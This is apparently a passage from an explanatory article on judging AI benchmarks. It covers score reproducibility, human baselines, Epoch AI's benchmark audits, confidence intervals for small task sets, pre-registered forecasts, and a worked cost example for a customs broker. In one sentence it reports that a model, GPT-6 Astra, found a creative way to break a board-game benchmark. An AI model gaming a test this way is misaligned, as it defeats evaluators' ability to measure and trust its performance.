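Testers also need to describe how they got a score. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but says testers often don't publish enough detail for anyone to find the exact cause. The required answer format can also affect scores. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, scored 15% on this four-option exam, below the 25% expected from guessing, because Epoch AI gives no credit for answers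 in the wrong format.

Epoch AI recommends running all models in one standard scaffold to compare them, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do, though this makes results harder to reproduce. Testers should also give the cost and date of each run. In the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports research finding that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter over the past three years. At that rate, a task that cost $50 last year would now cost about $4.

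Without a human baseline, readers can't tell whether a score of 60% is poor or excellent. The maintainers who reviewed code for METR rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes, so holding AI-written code to a standard of 100% would have been unfair. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with people. The obvious reason is cost, since professionals have to be paid for hours of work that only serves to set the baseline.

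### Epoch AI's audits

Few buyers have time to check all this themselves. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which it describes as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. In the batch announced on 23 October, it verified one benchmark, judged three flawed and lacked enough information to reach a verdict on four.

Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common faults are, and they may not be typical. But missing information was the most frequent problem among them, and it is among the easiest to fix, because a benchmark's makers can usually publish their instructions, settings and grading rules without writing new tasks.

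Openness can conflict with keeping the answers secret. Epoch AI publishes the records of many of its own test runs, including how it scored each answer, but blocks automated visitors from them to make them less likely to end up in training data. An auditor's own tests can also fail. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break its board-game benchmark.

An audit can find a wrong key or an unfair grader. It can't show that a sound test forecasts performance at work.

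### Realism and precision

Realistic tasks take so long to write and mark that most realistic tests are small. If a model completes 8 of 11 tasks, its success rate is 73%, but the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 90%. Another model that completes 6 has an interval from 28% to 79%, so the test can't show which is better. On an exam with 2,500 questions, a score of 73% has a margin of error of less than two percentage points. The exam can distinguish between models with similar scores, but its questions are less relevant to the buyer.

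For a large enough sample, the approximate margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80%, a tester would need about 290 tasks for each model. If each of the 580 results took 109 minutes to review, as on GDPval, the reviewers would need more than 1,000 hours. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed, because an unusually hard task then affects both.

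Adding new tasks makes a score more precise than repeating the same few tasks does. Suppose a model always completes a third of all possible tasks, never completes another third, and has an even chance on the rest, roughly as METR found for GPT-5 on tasks of around two hours. With 11 tasks run once each, the standard error of its score is 15 points. Running each task six times reduces this only to 13, since the 11 tasks may still be easier or harder than usual. Running 22 different tasks once each reduces it to 11, with 22 runs instead of 66. Repeats are most useful for identifying which tasks the model completes reliably.

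A buyer can combine a large exam with a small realistic test. The simplest way is to use the exam to rule out weak models and spend the reviewers' time on the two or three that remain. A buyer can also average the two kinds of evidence, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose a model's score on a broad index suggests that it will complete 60% of a firm's tasks, and such forecasts have typically missed by 10 points. The model then completes 8 of the firm's 11 trial tasks, a result with a standard error of about 13 points. Weighting each figure by one over its squared error gives

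(60/10² + 73/13²) / (1/10² + 1/13²) ≈ 65%

with a standard error of about 8 points. The 95% interval is now roughly 49% to 80%, compared with 43% to 90% from the trial alone. The firm can do this only if it knows how far earlier forecasts missed, which means it must have recorded them.

### Recording forecasts before the trial

Comparing a new benchmark with older ones is a weak substitute for such a record. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that few, if any, benchmarks have been validated, so the older ones may themselves be invalid.

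A direct test of predictive validity starts with work that the models have not yet tried and a rule for what counts as acceptable. Researchers forecast each model's success rate from its benchmark scores and publish the forecasts before the models do the work. Reviewers who haven't seen the forecasts then judge the work, and the researchers compare the actual success rates with the forecasts. Here is an invented example, in percentages.

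| Model | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 22 |
| B | 50 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 41 |
| D | 70 | 50 |

The forecasts ranked the models correctly, and the predicted gain of 30 points from A to D was close to the actual 28. But the forecasts were about 19 points too high on average. A buyer could rely on this benchmark to rank models and estimate gains between them, but not to predict how well a given model would perform.

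Researchers have to record their forecasts before the trial because it is easy to find a benchmark that fits the results afterwards. A random ordering of four models has a one in 24 chance of being right, so someone who searched 40 unrelated benchmarks after the trial would have an 82% chance of finding at least one with the right order.

The forecasts should also be more accurate than those from a simpler method. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, examines whether a benchmark adds information beyond a model's general capability. An even simpler method is to predict from the model's release date, since newer models are usually better at most things.

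No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run this test in full on new work. The closest is *One Capability or Many?* (2026), in which Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analysing a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Four of the twelve benchmarks, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, stand in for paid work. Zhu predicted the scores on each of these four from the other eleven benchmarks, using 96 combinations of model and effort setting that had results on all twelve.

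Predictions based on three underlying abilities were slightly better than predictions based on one, reducing squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. This improvement appeared with the linear statistical methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. The four work-related benchmarks did not form a separate ability. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main ability, so it would be a strong alternative to any benchmark-based forecast.

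Zhu's results suggest that other benchmarks add little to a good general index when predicting a model's score on a work-related benchmark. But Zhu was predicting existing benchmark scores, not performance at work. The eleven other benchmarks also included the remaining three work-related ones, and Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four together would have been a sharper test. Ho and colleagues' predictions of METR's time horizons are similarly limited because they also predict one test from others. *RehearsalBench* compared its scores with real changes at companies, but the task it tested was forecasting.

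Epoch AI could run the full test with little extra work. It has a general index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, and it also tries leading models on its own staff's work. If it published a prediction based on the index before each trial, the trials would test the index as well as the models.

### Is a ten-point gain worth a new model?

The customs broker can do the same on a smaller scale. It uses model A, whose drafts are acceptable 70% of the time, and is considering model B, which scores ten points higher on a public agent benchmark. Checking a draft takes 15 minutes, and redoing an unacceptable one by hand takes another 60, so a declaration averages 33 minutes with A.

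If a ten-point benchmark gain carried over fully to work, B would save six minutes per declaration, or 200 hours a month on 2,000 declarations. But in the broker's last two changes of model, each point gained on the benchmark came with a gain of only about 0.6 points at work, so the broker records a forecast of 76% for B. It then tests B on 200 randomly chosen declarations from last year. Staff have already judged A's drafts of these, so they only need to check B's, which takes 50 hours.

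| Declarations | Number | A's acceptable drafts | B's acceptable drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 160 | 128 (80%) | 130 (81%) |
| Complex | 40 | 12 (30%) | 20 (50%) |
| All | 200 | 140 (70%) | 150 (75%) |

B's 75% is close to the forecast. At that rate it would save 100 hours a month, worth $4,000 at $40 an hour. B costs 60 cents more per declaration, or $1,200 a month, so the net saving would be $2,800 a month. If new instructions and extra checks cost $8,400, the broker would recover that in three months, so the change is worthwhile only if the broker expects to keep B for longer.

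The results by type suggest using B only for complex declarations. On routine ones, B's lead of two drafts could easily be chance, and even if it is real, the time saved is worth less than B's extra cost. On complex ones, B succeeded wherever A had and on eight more. If the models were equally good, all eight differences would favour the same model less than 1% of the time. Using B only for the 400 complex declarations each month would save $2,960 after its extra cost, slightly more than using it for everything.

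The trial included only 40 complex declarations, so B's true success rate on them could be from about 35% to 65%. At 35%, the saving would be $560 a month, and the broker would need 15 months to recover the $8,400. The broker could start with complex declarations alone and count the acceptable drafts. After a month, it would know B's success rate on them to within about five percentage points.
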